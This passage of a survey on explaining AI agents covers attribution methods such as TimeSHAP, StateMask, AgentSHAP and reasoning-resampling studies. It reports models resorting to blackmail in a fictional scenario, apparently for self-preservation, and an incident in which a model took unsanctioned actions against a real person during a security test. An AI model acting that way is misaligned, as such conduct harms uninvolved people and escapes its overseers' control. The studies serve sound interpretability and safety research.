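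The players in the Shapley game can be events, features or individual values, such as the amount of one payment. TimeSHAP hides a player by replacing it with averages from the training data, then estimates the Shapley values with KernelSHAP's regression. Long histories have too many coalitions to sample well, so TimeSHAP groups the older events into one player. It chooses the cutoff by working backwards from the latest event until the combined attribution of everything older falls below a chosen threshold.

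Bento and colleagues applied the method to a model that detects criminals taking over bank accounts. The median history had about 139 events, and grouping reduced this to 14. On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score. In one case, the current transaction contributed only 0.001 to a score of 0.84. The largest contribution, 0.48, came from a change to the account settings four events earlier. A login and a transaction followed that change, and fraud analysts recognise this sequence as common in stolen accounts.

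TimeSHAP also gave a high attribution to the client's age, and a later audit found that false alarm rates differed for older clients. This is evidence that the method can point to a real problem. The individual numbers are less reliable, because even after grouping, the standard deviation of an event's attribution over ten runs was about as large as its mean. Grouping can also hide important events, because two old events with large but opposite effects would have a combined attribution near zero.

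TimeSHAP needs no simulator, but the analyst must be able to feed complete histories to the model. Bento and colleagues used up to 32,000 altered histories per explanation, so explaining every step of a 200-step episode could take 6.4 million altered histories. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to a model that makes a prediction at every step of a patient's stay in intensive care. The adapted method explains each prediction using all the steps up to that point, as a method for explaining an agent would also have to do.

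Unlike the two models, the vehicle chooses actions that become part of its history. If an analyst removes the first sign from the vehicle's memory, the history still contains the right turn that the sign caused. The vehicle may infer the sign's content from that turn, and the sign's importance score will then be too low.

### Which step mattered

After a failed episode, an investigator may want to know which decision to examine before asking about its inputs. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the importance of a step by how much return the agent loses if it acts at random from there for n steps:

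$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[G_t]$$

Here π′(t, n) is the agent's policy with random actions at steps t to t + n − 1. At the first junction, this loss is 0 for the arrow agent and 5 points for the distance agent, so the importance of a step depends on the agent as well as the task.

To estimate the loss, Grushin and colleagues save the environment at step t, finish the episode normally, and then repeat it from the same point with random actions. They stop when the estimate is precise enough, which *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a shorter account of the method, defines as 95% confidence that the average loss is within 0.2 of the true value. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 between runs, that takes about 100 reruns for one step and one value of n. If the environment is deterministic but can't save its state, the analyst can replay the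 episode from the start.

The result depends on n, the number of consecutive actions randomised. In the Atari shooting game Beamrider, one random action usually had little effect on an agent's score, while 16 in a row were usually enough to lower it. A test that randomises one action at a time could therefore rate every step as unimportant even though the agent needs to act well throughout the sequence.

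Reruns are too slow for monitoring an agent as it acts, so Grushin and colleagues also use a faster measure, the gap between the log-probabilities of the agent's most and least likely actions. They measured how this gap relates to the losses in reruns and used that relationship to calculate a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before its expected loss is likely to exceed a chosen limit. For one Beamrider agent, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of its losses. These margins would help a human supervisor decide when to watch, although more than half of the losses fell outside those moments.

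*CARL* (2025), a method for training language-model agents, treats a step as critical if the agent's choice of action is uncertain, which it estimates by sampling several actions from the same state. This is nearly the opposite of the gap used by Grushin and colleagues, which tends to be large when the agent is confident. The gap is suited to finding steps where a random action would be disastrous, and *CARL*'s measure to finding steps where the agent itself might choose different actions. The three road-sign agents are never uncertain, so *CARL*'s measure is zero at both junctions, even though a wrong turn at the second always ends the drive.

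If only recordings are available, a model can learn to predict the return from them. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, 2023) trains such a model on videos of episodes, then masks parts of a video to find the states on which the prediction depends. But these states explain the model's prediction, and they may not contain any important decision by the agent. For example, a frame that shows the agent already far ahead may be very informative about the final score. For the vehicles, every recorded drive has the same return, so the model would have nothing to learn.

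### StateMask

Testing each step separately takes many reruns. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a neural network to find the steps at which an agent could act at random without changing its total reward. At each step, the network either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one. The agent's policy π stays fixed, and the network learns by reinforcement learning to make the difference

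$$\big|\,J(\pi_{\text{masked}}) - J(\pi)\,\big|$$

as small as possible, where J is the expected total reward. The training also encourages the network to mask many steps, since otherwise it could succeed by never masking any. The probability that it keeps the agent's action is the importance of the step.

StateMask is a black-box method because it needs only observations and chosen actions from the agent, but it also needs a simulator. Training ranged from 800 steps for cart-pole to 80 million for StarCraft II. Once trained, its network can score every step of a new episode without further reruns.

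Over ten games, the masked agents' rewards differed from the originals' by 5.17% on average. The largest difference was 14.98%, in the card game DouDizhu. Cheng and colleagues then compared StateMask with three other methods. For each recorded episode, they took the steps that a method ranked highest, found the longest unbroken run among them, and replayed the episode with random actions during that run. The fidelity score was

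$$\log\frac{\text{change in reward}}{\text{largest possible change}} - \log\frac{\text{length of the run}}{\text{length of the episode}}$$

StateMask scored highest in all ten games. The comparison favours it somewhat, because both the test and StateMask's training use random actions. The score also favours short runs of steps. Losing a tenth of the possible reward over 1% of an episode counts the same as losing all of it over 10%.

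A second test disrupted the agents at the 10% of steps that each method ranked as most important. In Pong, this lowered the win rate by 84.9 percentage points for StateMask's steps and 63.0 for those from EDGE, the next best method. In Connect 4, the drops were much closer, at 35.4 and 33.3 points. Cheng and colleagues also retrained agents from the important steps onwards, which raised win rates by between 0.5 and 2.4 percentage points in the four games they highlight. StateMask evidently finds steps where the agents are vulnerable, but those steps offered little room for improvement.

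StateMask can miss important steps whose effects cancel. Cheng and colleagues specify that a random action must differ from the agent's own, so masking a junction with only two possible turns reverses the turn. Reversing only one of the distance agent's turns makes it fail, but reversing both sends it left and then right, which reaches the goal. Masking both junctions therefore preserves all 8 points, and StateMask could rate both turns as unimportant. Such exact cancellation is less likely in games with many actions, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the general problem.

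### Successors to StateMask

*RICE* (2024) simplifies the training by using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and giving the mask network a bonus whenever it masks a step. It then retrains the agent, using the most important states as additional starting points.

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends the idea to several agents acting together. Each agent has its own mask network, and the agents share lists of the states they have masked so that they don't all explore the same ones. Maliha and Hougen report better fidelity than earlier methods, including in simulated highway driving and football. But their procedure keeps training the agents' policies along with the masks, so it is better suited to a developer whose agents are still learning than to an outsider who wants to explain a finished agent.

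A robot's mistakes are often small errors in movement, which random actions can model poorly. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) therefore trains an adversary that adds a small, limited disturbance to each action of a fixed policy and learns which disturbances do the most harm. A second network estimates the consequences and scores each state in a set of demonstrations. The scores determine how often each state appears in later training. Because they describe a worst case, a high score means that a small error could do a lot of harm in that state, whether or not the robot is likely to make one.

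### Agents that choose at random

A different problem arises when an analyst redraws the agent's choice at one step and lets the run continue. If the agent chooses partly at random, its later choices will change too. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that an irrelevant early step can therefore seem important. In Mahale's example, a step that affects nothing comes before the decisive choice. Redrawing either one lowers the expected outcome by 0.5, because redrawing the irrelevant step also redraws the decisive choice.

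Shah addresses this by selecting the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. In 60 runs of the example, this rule always selected the final step, which mostly copies the decisive choice. Mahale reuses the original random numbers for the later steps, so that only the redrawn choice and its consequences change. The irrelevant step then scores exactly zero. But the decisive step also scores zero in about one run in ten, when its direct effect and its effect through the later step cancel. Mahale argues that Shah's rule identifies when the outcome became fixed, while the second rule identifies which choice made the difference.

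Placebo reruns like those of Canale and Soulis would also work here. In a run of Mahale's example where both choices were 1, the irrelevant step scores 0 and the decisive one scores −0.45. The method doesn't require control over the agent's random numbers, but it does need enough reruns to estimate two averages for every step.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) tested how many reruns are enough, using 172 steps from a language-model agent's attempts at simulated household tasks. At each step, Zhang ran the original action and four alternatives 16 times each, then repeated the procedure with new random numbers, for 27,520 continuations in all. Effect sizes in the two sets had a correlation of 0.736, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.330. When the first set used one run per action instead of 16, both correlations fell to 0.236.

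Rankings within a single episode agreed better, with a median correlation of 0.6 in the 29 of 43 episodes where Zhang could calculate one. But only 3 of the 172 steps had an effect clearly different from zero. If success and failure are equally likely, comparing 16 runs of the original action with 64 of the alternatives gives a difference with a standard error of 0.14, so noise can easily hide an effect of 10 or 20 percentage points. With 80 reruns per step, an investigator can find a decision that changes the outcome dramatically, but the ranking of the other decisions is not very reliable.

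## Language-model agents: prompts, tools and earlier steps

Before applying any of these methods to a language-model agent, the analyst has to divide the agent's text into features. A feature can be as small as a word or as large as a document.

### Words, sentences and whole documents

Single words are usually too small to delete when testing which parts of a prompt affect an agent's behavior. Suppose a shop's agent has the instruction "Do not refund orders older than 30 days." Deleting "not" reverses the rule instead of removing it, and deleting "30" leaves a garbled sentence. To see how the agent behaves without the rule, we have to delete the whole sentence. Using larger pieces also takes fewer queries, but a single score for a page of instructions can't show which line mattered.

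*Bridge Evidence* deleted whole documents. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) treats each symptom in a patient description as one feature. Other researchers use the agent's tools, blocks of its instructions or sentences it wrote earlier as features.

Hiding a piece of text is easier than hiding a sensor reading. An agent can run without one of its tools, and Naudot and colleagues point out that even an empty prompt is a valid input. Most of the studies below leave the piece out, which avoids the choice between marginal and conditional replacement. This resembles Baseline Shapley, with absence as the single baseline. Leaving text out can still produce odd inputs. If a customer writes "see the attached receipt" and the analyst has deleted the receipt, the agent may ask where it is, and the analyst learns little about how the agent uses receipts.

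### Turning an answer into a number

Shapley values and regressions need a numerical output, but an agent produces sentences and actions. One solution is to use the probability of a particular word or action. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) uses the probability that a model continues "3+2=" with "5". Measuring this probability takes one query per prompt if the model's probabilities are available, and many if they aren't.

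Another solution is to measure how similar the new answer is to the original one. A second model, called an embedding model, turns each answer r into a list of numbers E(r), and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$v(K) = \frac{E(r_K)\cdot E(r_F)}{\lVert E(r_K)\rVert\,\lVert E(r_F)\rVert}$$

Here $r_F$ is the answer with every feature present and $r_K$ is the answer with only those in K. The method works for any text, but what counts as similar depends on the embedding model. "We have approved your refund" and "We have not approved your refund" differ by one word, so they may get a high similarity even though the customer would see them as opposites.

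A third option is to check whether the agent completed its task, which explains the outcome instead of the behaviour. Suppose a shop's agent wrongly grants a refund because it has read an outdated policy document, and refuses when the document is removed. If the score is similarity to the original answer, the document gets a positive attribution because it led to that answer. If the score is task success, it gets a negative attribution because it made the answer wrong.

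### Random answers and the Shapley axioms

Shapley's axioms assume that each coalition has one fixed value, but a language model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently each time. Naudot and colleagues worked out which axioms still hold in that case.

Suppose the shop's agent always approves a refund when it has both the customer's receipt and the delivery record, and half the time otherwise. These probabilities are the same as the two-condition agent's, so each document has a Shapley value of 0.25. The calculation uses the result for "receipt only" twice, once for the receipt's share and once for the delivery record's. If the analyst reruns the agent for each use, the two results may differ.

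In an unlucky case, the agent refuses with no documents, approves with the receipt alone and refuses with the record alone. The receipt's attribution is then ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1. When the analyst repeats the runs for the delivery record, the agent happens to approve with the record alone and refuse with the receipt alone, so the record also gets 1. The attributions add up to 2 although the output rose by only 1, which violates the efficiency axiom.

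Naudot and colleagues address this by storing the first result for each coalition and reusing it. With the first set of results above, the receipt gets 1 and the record gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. The total is now correct, and all the axioms hold for the stored results. But the explanation gives the receipt all the credit, even though the two documents play identical roles in the agent. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that reusing results can make a model look less random than it is.

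It is better to run each coalition many times, store the average and reuse it. In this example, the standard error of each attribution is 0.43 with one run per coalition, 0.10 with 20 runs and 0.04 with 100. Another option is to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. But if the agent normally runs at a higher temperature, the test may never show its rarer actions.

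Naudot and colleagues also compared two shortcuts. Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time from the complete prompt. The sliding-window method calculates Shapley values within a small group of neighbouring features while keeping everything outside the group, then moves along the text. The table gives the number of coalition evaluations for ten features.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Nullity | Evaluations |
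|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new run for every comparison | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley values, stored results | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three features | no | no | yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | 11 |

The "yes" entries are conditional. For example, symmetry guarantees two features equal attributions only if they have equal effects in the analyst's runs, which is unlikely when the agent's answers are random.

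In one test of the methods, GPT-4.1-mini had to name a disease from a list of symptoms. Stored results agreed most consistently with the standard calculation, while leave-one-out's agreement varied widely with the number of symptoms. The standard calculation was random here, so even a perfect method could not have matched it exactly.

### Which tool produced the answer

Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, treats an agent's tools as the players. The value of a set of tools is the similarity between the agent's answer with only those tools and its answer with all of them. Horovicz first removes each tool on its own and then tests a random selection of other subsets. With n tools and a sampling ratio ρ, this takes about

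$$n + \rho\,(2^n - n - 1)$$

runs. For eight tools and a ratio of one half, that is about 130 runs instead of 256. But at a fixed ratio, each extra tool still roughly doubles the work, and 20 tools would need more than 500,000 runs.

The tests used GPT-4o-mini and working tools from API-Bank, a benchmark for tool use.

| Test | Tools available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain nine prompts three times each | 3 | Average similarity of 0.945 between repeated sets of scores; the expected tool always ranked first |
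| Remove the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tool | not stated | Similarity to the original answer fell by 0.67 or 0.05 |
| Add four irrelevant tools | 7 | Average score of 0.53 for the expected tool and 0.07 for irrelevant ones; the expected tool ranked first for 6 of 7 prompts |
| Ask about mathematics, finance and general knowledge | 6 | Average scores of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.57 for the expected tools, which ranked first 86% of the time |

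AgentSHAP can evidently find the one relevant tool for a simple question, but these tests are weaker evidence that its scores are accurate. Three tools have only eight subsets, and the method tries more than half of them, so the first test leaves little room for sampling error. The removal test isn't independent of the scores, because the drop in similarity after removing a tool is already part of that tool's Shapley value. Some of the 0.07 for irrelevant tools may be noise, since the agent can word the same answer differently on each run.

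Comparing answers also misses the agent's other actions. For example, one of API-Bank's tools books hotels. If a user asked for a room and the agent, without that tool, falsely replied that it had booked one, the reply would closely resemble the truthful reply it gives with the tool. The tool's importance score would therefore be near zero, even though no room is booked without it.

Removing a tool also removes its description from the prompt, so a tool the agent never calls can still get a score if its description affects the answer. Horovicz adds that the scores don't show which tools work well only in combination, or the order in which the agent called the tools. They also cover only a single question and answer, whereas a tool's importance may change over a conversation.

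### The cost of explaining ten tools

Suppose an agent with ten tools either succeeds or fails at a task, and we run it 20 times with each subset of tools we test.

| Method | Subsets evaluated | Runs of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 220 |
| AgentSHAP's sampling at a ratio of one half | 517 | 10,340 |
| Exact Shapley values, stored results | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| Exact Shapley values, new runs for every comparison | 10,240 | 204,800 |

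At ten cents a run, computing exact Shapley values with stored results would cost about $2,000 for one task. In the noisiest case, where the agent succeeds half the time whatever tools it has, each tool's Shapley value would have a standard error of about 0.024. Leave-one-out would cost $22, but its standard error would be 0.16, so it could detect only a tool that makes a very large difference.

Sampling random orders uses runs more efficiently than the exact calculation. With ten tools, each order takes 11 runs. In the same noisy case, about 860 orders, or 9,500 runs, give the same precision as the exact calculation does with 20,480 runs. The exact calculation is less efficient because it runs every subset equally often, even though the results with no tools and with all ten count far more than most others.

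Sampling random orders saves more runs as the number of tools grows. With 20 tools, sampling 860 orders takes about 18,000 runs, while the exact calculation takes 21 million. Sampling needs more runs if a tool's effect depends heavily on which other tools are present.

### The steps of a skill

A skill here is a file of written instructions that an agent loads for one kind of task, such as filling in an offer letter. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*SkillShapley*, 2026) divided three skills by hand into 9, 10 and 11 blocks. They tested every possible selection of blocks, 3,584 in total, on three cases each, and used the agent's success rate as the value of each selection.

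Leave-one-out gave many blocks the same score. This isn't surprising, because a success rate on three cases can take only four values. Shapley values average over hundreds of versions and produced a clearer ranking. When the researchers removed blocks in order of importance, success fell fastest with the Shapley ranking. But they calculated the ranking and the success rates from the same results, so the test doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for new cases.

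One of the highest-valued blocks (0.1155), from a factory-scheduling skill, told the agent to keep a job on its usual machine unless this caused a long delay, in which case it should look for another. A sentence in the offer-letter skill that explained why a formatting problem occurs had a value of −0.0194, which is too small to show that the sentence did any harm. Liu and colleagues conclude that useful blocks connect a condition to an action, while background facts often don't affect what the agent does next.

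For longer skills, Liu and colleagues propose testing at most 3n² versions, where n is the number of blocks, or 300 versions for ten blocks. Their method favours versions that differ by one block from several already tested, so each new result allows several comparisons. In a pilot with ten blocks, 99 versions yielded 206 comparisons, compared with 130 for random orders. When few versions could be tested, the method came closer to the exact values than four other estimators. Its estimates are biased because it concentrates on the parts of the calculation that seem most uncertain, so Liu and colleagues recommend it for ranking blocks.

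They also warn about procedures in which each step needs the result of the one before. Removing an intermediate step may make every later step fail, so that step gets a large value whether or not its instructions are any good.

### A regression on parts of a prompt

Lauziere and colleagues fit a regression instead, much as LIME does. Before the query "3+2=", they placed at most one of seven instructions and any subset of ten solved examples, five of which had wrong answers. This gave 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. They could run all of them because each needed only one word of output.

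The score was the probability of "5" divided by its probability after the query alone. The table shows how much four of the texts changed the score on average.

| Text added | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | +0.045 | −3.057 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | +0.069 | −2.929 |
| "2+3=5" | +0.228 | +0.127 |
| "2+2=3" | −0.586 | −0.144 |

The encouragement lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score slightly more than the instruction to ignore what followed. Someone judging the instructions by their meaning would not have predicted this. All five wrong examples lowered the score of both models.

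The sum of separate effects explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. Much of the rest came from interactions. For instance, two wrong examples together tended to do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. Including interactions among up to four examples raised the figures to about 85% and 80%.

The simpler regression is badly wrong about the query on its own, where the score is 1 by definition but the fitted values are 1.604 for Mistral-7B and 3.324 for GPT-OSS-20B. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same weakness in LIME. Lauziere and colleagues convert their coefficients into percentages of these fitted values, so the percentages don't measure the effect of adding a text to the bare query.

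The coefficients correlated with Shapley values at 0.969 and 0.997. Lauziere and colleagues take this as validation, but a close match is expected when the data contain every combination of texts. Each coefficient is then the average effect of adding one text, and a Shapley value averages the same effects with different weights.

### Replacing a step of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. To measure a sentence's importance, an analyst could delete it and keep everything after it, but the later sentences may repeat or depend on it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, replace the sentence instead and let the model write the rest again. The analyst

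1. keeps the reasoning up to the sentence, lets the model continue from there 100 times and records the final answers;
2. does the same with the sentence left in;
3. discards runs from the first set in which the model wrote a sentence with much the same meaning as the original;
4. compares the final answers in the two sets.

Without the third step, a sentence that the model nearly always writes would seem unimportant, because it would still be present in most of the comparison runs. The measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers a:

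$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p_{\text{replaced}}(a)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{replaced}}(a)}{p_{\text{kept}}(a)}$$

The importance of a sentence is zero if replacing it makes no difference. If the model is right 90% of the time with the sentence and 50% of the time without it, and there is only one possible wrong answer, the importance is 0.51.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They examined one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and testing every sentence in a solution of that length takes about 14,400 continuations. The analyst also has to see the reasoning and restart the model partway through it, which ordinary query access may not allow.

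They compared the results with a simpler test, in which they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. Calculations had the largest effect in that test, but sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more with resampling. An interrupted model can't answer correctly until it has done the necessary calculation. If it is free to continue, it will often do that calculation anyway, although a new plan can lead it to do a different calculation.

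An idea can also return several sentences after the analyst has replaced it, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, keep resampling until the idea stays out of the rest of the reasoning. They tested four models in a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four replacements. Removing them had almost no effect on the decision (importance of about 0.001 to 0.003), although a reader of the reasoning could easily mistake this stated motive for the cause. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

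Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences written by people usually changed the blackmail rate very little. When the researchers instead resampled until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some of these sentences eliminated blackmail. A small effect from a sentence written by a person is therefore weak evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter.

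Removing a piece of the prompt can also have too small an effect because text the model wrote under its influence remains. Macar and colleagues studied 40 multiple-choice questions on which a model had followed a hint towards a wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint but kept part of the reasoning the model had written under its influence. The more of that reasoning they kept, the more often the model still gave the hinted answer. A deleted document may likewise still influence an agent through the agent's later steps, as the deleted road sign did through the vehicle's right turn.

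### Changing one fact and replaying an incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The actions caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In their technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the person was real.

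On long tasks, agents often replace their history with a written summary to save space. The investigators took such a summary from just before the key action and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator supplied the results of its tool calls.

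Adding information about the target did not change how often the model went ahead. Even with all 16 edits, it did so in every replay. When the investigators also added an explicit instruction not to, it went ahead in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate under that instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly had a much larger effect than the information.

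These were handwritten edits, so the model might have overlooked them, as in Macar and colleagues' experiments. To check this, Järviniemi and colleagues asked it directly about the target and the limits of the test. After about four edits on average, it answered more often than not that going ahead would cause harm and was out of scope. The model could therefore use the information to answer a question, even when that information didn't stop it from acting.

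The simulator is a possible weakness, because a model that suspects its surroundings are fake may act differently. The investigators excluded GPT-6 Astra from this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often, but they consider the problem minor for Mythos 5.

The replays can't show how often the agent would reach this point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind in 9 of the 43 original runs. Every replay started from one of those 9 runs, at a point where the model was already about to act.

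## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

An explanation should match what the agent uses, a property researchers call faithfulness. It should be stable, meaning it doesn't change when nothing relevant has changed. It should also help a person predict or correct the agent. These properties need separate tests because an explanation can have some without the others. For example, the one-question tree that copies the distance agent by using the arrow is stable, because refitting it to the same log gives the same rule. It is also useful as long as the signs are intact. But it is false, because the agent uses distance and not the arrow.

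### Hiding features and revealing them

In a deletion test, the analyst hides the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks how much the agent's output changes. In an insertion test, the analyst starts with all features hidden and reveals the highest-ranked ones first. If the ranking is right, the output should change quickly in both tests.

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) defines two such measures for text. Comprehensiveness is how often the model's answer changes when the k most important parts of the input are missing. Sufficiency is how often the answer stays the same when only those parts remain. Both are averages over different values of k.

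Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. One vehicle turns right if the arrow points right or the distance is 10, and an explanation ranks the arrow first. The arrow alone guarantees the turn, so the explanation passes the sufficiency test. But the distance also guarantees it, so hiding the arrow changes nothing and the explanation fails the comprehensiveness test. A vehicle that turns right only when both conditions hold has an even chance of doing so in either test. The two vehicles have identical Shapley values, so these tests distinguish them when the attributions can't.

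*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers commonly measure the drop in an agent's performance instead of the change in its output. This suits an explanation of the return but can lead them to wrongly reject an explanation of an action. For instance, hiding the arrow at the first junction can change the arrow agent's turn but doesn't lower its score.

A test that hides a feature also has to replace it with something. Suppose one explanation of the arrow agent's right turn ranks the arrow first, and another wrongly ranks the distance first. The table gives the probability of a right turn after one step of each test.

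| Test | Replacement | Arrow ranked first | Distance ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | marginal | ½ | 1 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | marginal | 1 | ½ |
| Deletion (lower is better) | conditional | 1 | 1 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | conditional | 1 | 1 |

The correct explanation does better on both tests with marginal replacement. With conditional replacement, neither test distinguishes between the two, so the tests would seem to confirm the equal credit that conditional Shapley values give.

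If a method scores a feature by blacking it out and measuring the drop, a test that does the same is circular. It repeats the calculation, so it can't show whether blacking out features is a good way to find what the agent uses. Horovicz's removal test for tools had this weakness.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks a test of an explanation's faithfulness into three choices: which inputs to compare, how to assess each comparison and how to combine the assessments. Existing criteria differ in these choices and can rank the same explanations in different orders.

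### Agents built to use a known input

Another approach is to build an agent that depends on a particular input and check whether the method finds it, as we have done with the road signs. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this for video games. Their explanations were saliency maps, which colour each part of the screen according to its effect on the agent. They blur a small area around a point (i, j) and measure how far this shifts u, the scores that the network converts into action probabilities:

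$$S(i,j) = \tfrac12\,\lVert u(I) - u(I'_{ij})\rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the original screen and $I'_{ij}$ is the blurred one. The method tests every fifth pixel across and down an 80-by-80 screen, which takes 256 altered screens per frame.

To test saliency maps, researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen. For some agents these pixels showed an expert player's most likely move, and for others they were random. After training, every agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games, because the agents with real hints responded strongly to the hint pixels.

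*ReShap* contains a similar check, apparently by accident. One of its Ms. Pac-Man agents chose the same action throughout the recorded play, and its SHAP attributions were negligible, which is correct for an output that never varies.

A method that passes such a test can find one strong dependence, but it may still miss weaker ones or combinations of inputs. Knowing which inputs an agent uses also doesn't determine what score each should get, as LIME's varying scores for the two-condition agent showed.

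### Changing the game instead of the picture

Blurring part of the screen produces an image that the game would never draw. To test what people conclude from saliency maps, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, instead changed the state of the game, for example by moving an enemy, and let the game draw the new screen.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them that relied on saliency maps of agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

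Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend writing each claim in three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and how it behaves as a result. They tested three claims of this form on agents for two Atari games, using the blur method and two other kinds of saliency map.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map highlights the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks and the tunnel sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the saliency weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

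The second claim was that an agent playing the maze game Amidar may use the displayed score to track its place in a memorised route, since the score is often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues held the displayed score constant, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes affected the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because it died early, but the score's saliency stayed much the same. The changes in reward and saliency were only weakly correlated, at 0.04 to 0.27.

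The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for enemies that come close. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, an enemy's saliency had no consistent relationship with its distance from the player. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for establishing them. Their results are stronger evidence against the interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. The Amidar map correctly highlighted the score as something the agent responds to, but didn't show how the agent uses it. In Breakout, the agent may respond to tunnels on one side only. The test of aiming recorded only how the saliency changed, and recording where the agent sent the ball would have been more direct.

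### Later maps and a benchmark

Blur maps mark anything that shifts the agent's action scores, even if it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. In a chess example from *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), removing White's queen makes every move worse. Earlier methods therefore mark the queen as important, although it plays no part in the bishop move the program chose.

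Their method, SARFA, combines two quantities. The first, Δp, is how much the chosen move loses relative to the alternatives when a piece disappears. The second, K, is near 1 if the alternatives keep their values relative to one another and near 0 if they don't. A piece's saliency is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The queen has a small Δp, so its score is low. SARFA needs the agent's estimate of the return from each action, which most black-box agents don't reveal.

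Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players, with or without a map of the program's move.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Blur method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Earlier method based on the chosen action's value | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

According to these figures, players did worse with either of the older maps than with no map, although the paper's text describes the last method as marginally better than none. The experiment shows that SARFA's maps help people find a good move, but not that the program relied on the highlighted pieces. A map could help a player just by drawing attention to the right part of the board.

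Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, directly tested faithfulness to the agent. They compared five methods, including LIME, SARFA and the blur method, on four games. They avoided deletion tests because they are too similar to how the methods make their maps. Their insertion test started from a fully hidden screen and revealed about 1% of the pixels at a time, beginning with the most salient.

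This did not remove the circularity, because an insertion test must also hide the rest of the screen somehow. Huber and colleagues tried hiding it with black and with random noise. The table shows the Pac-Man results for occlusion, the simplest method, which covers one patch at a time with a single colour. The numbers measure how quickly the agent's estimate of its future reward recovered, so higher is better.

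| Map | Test hides pixels with black | Test hides pixels with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | about the same as a random map | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

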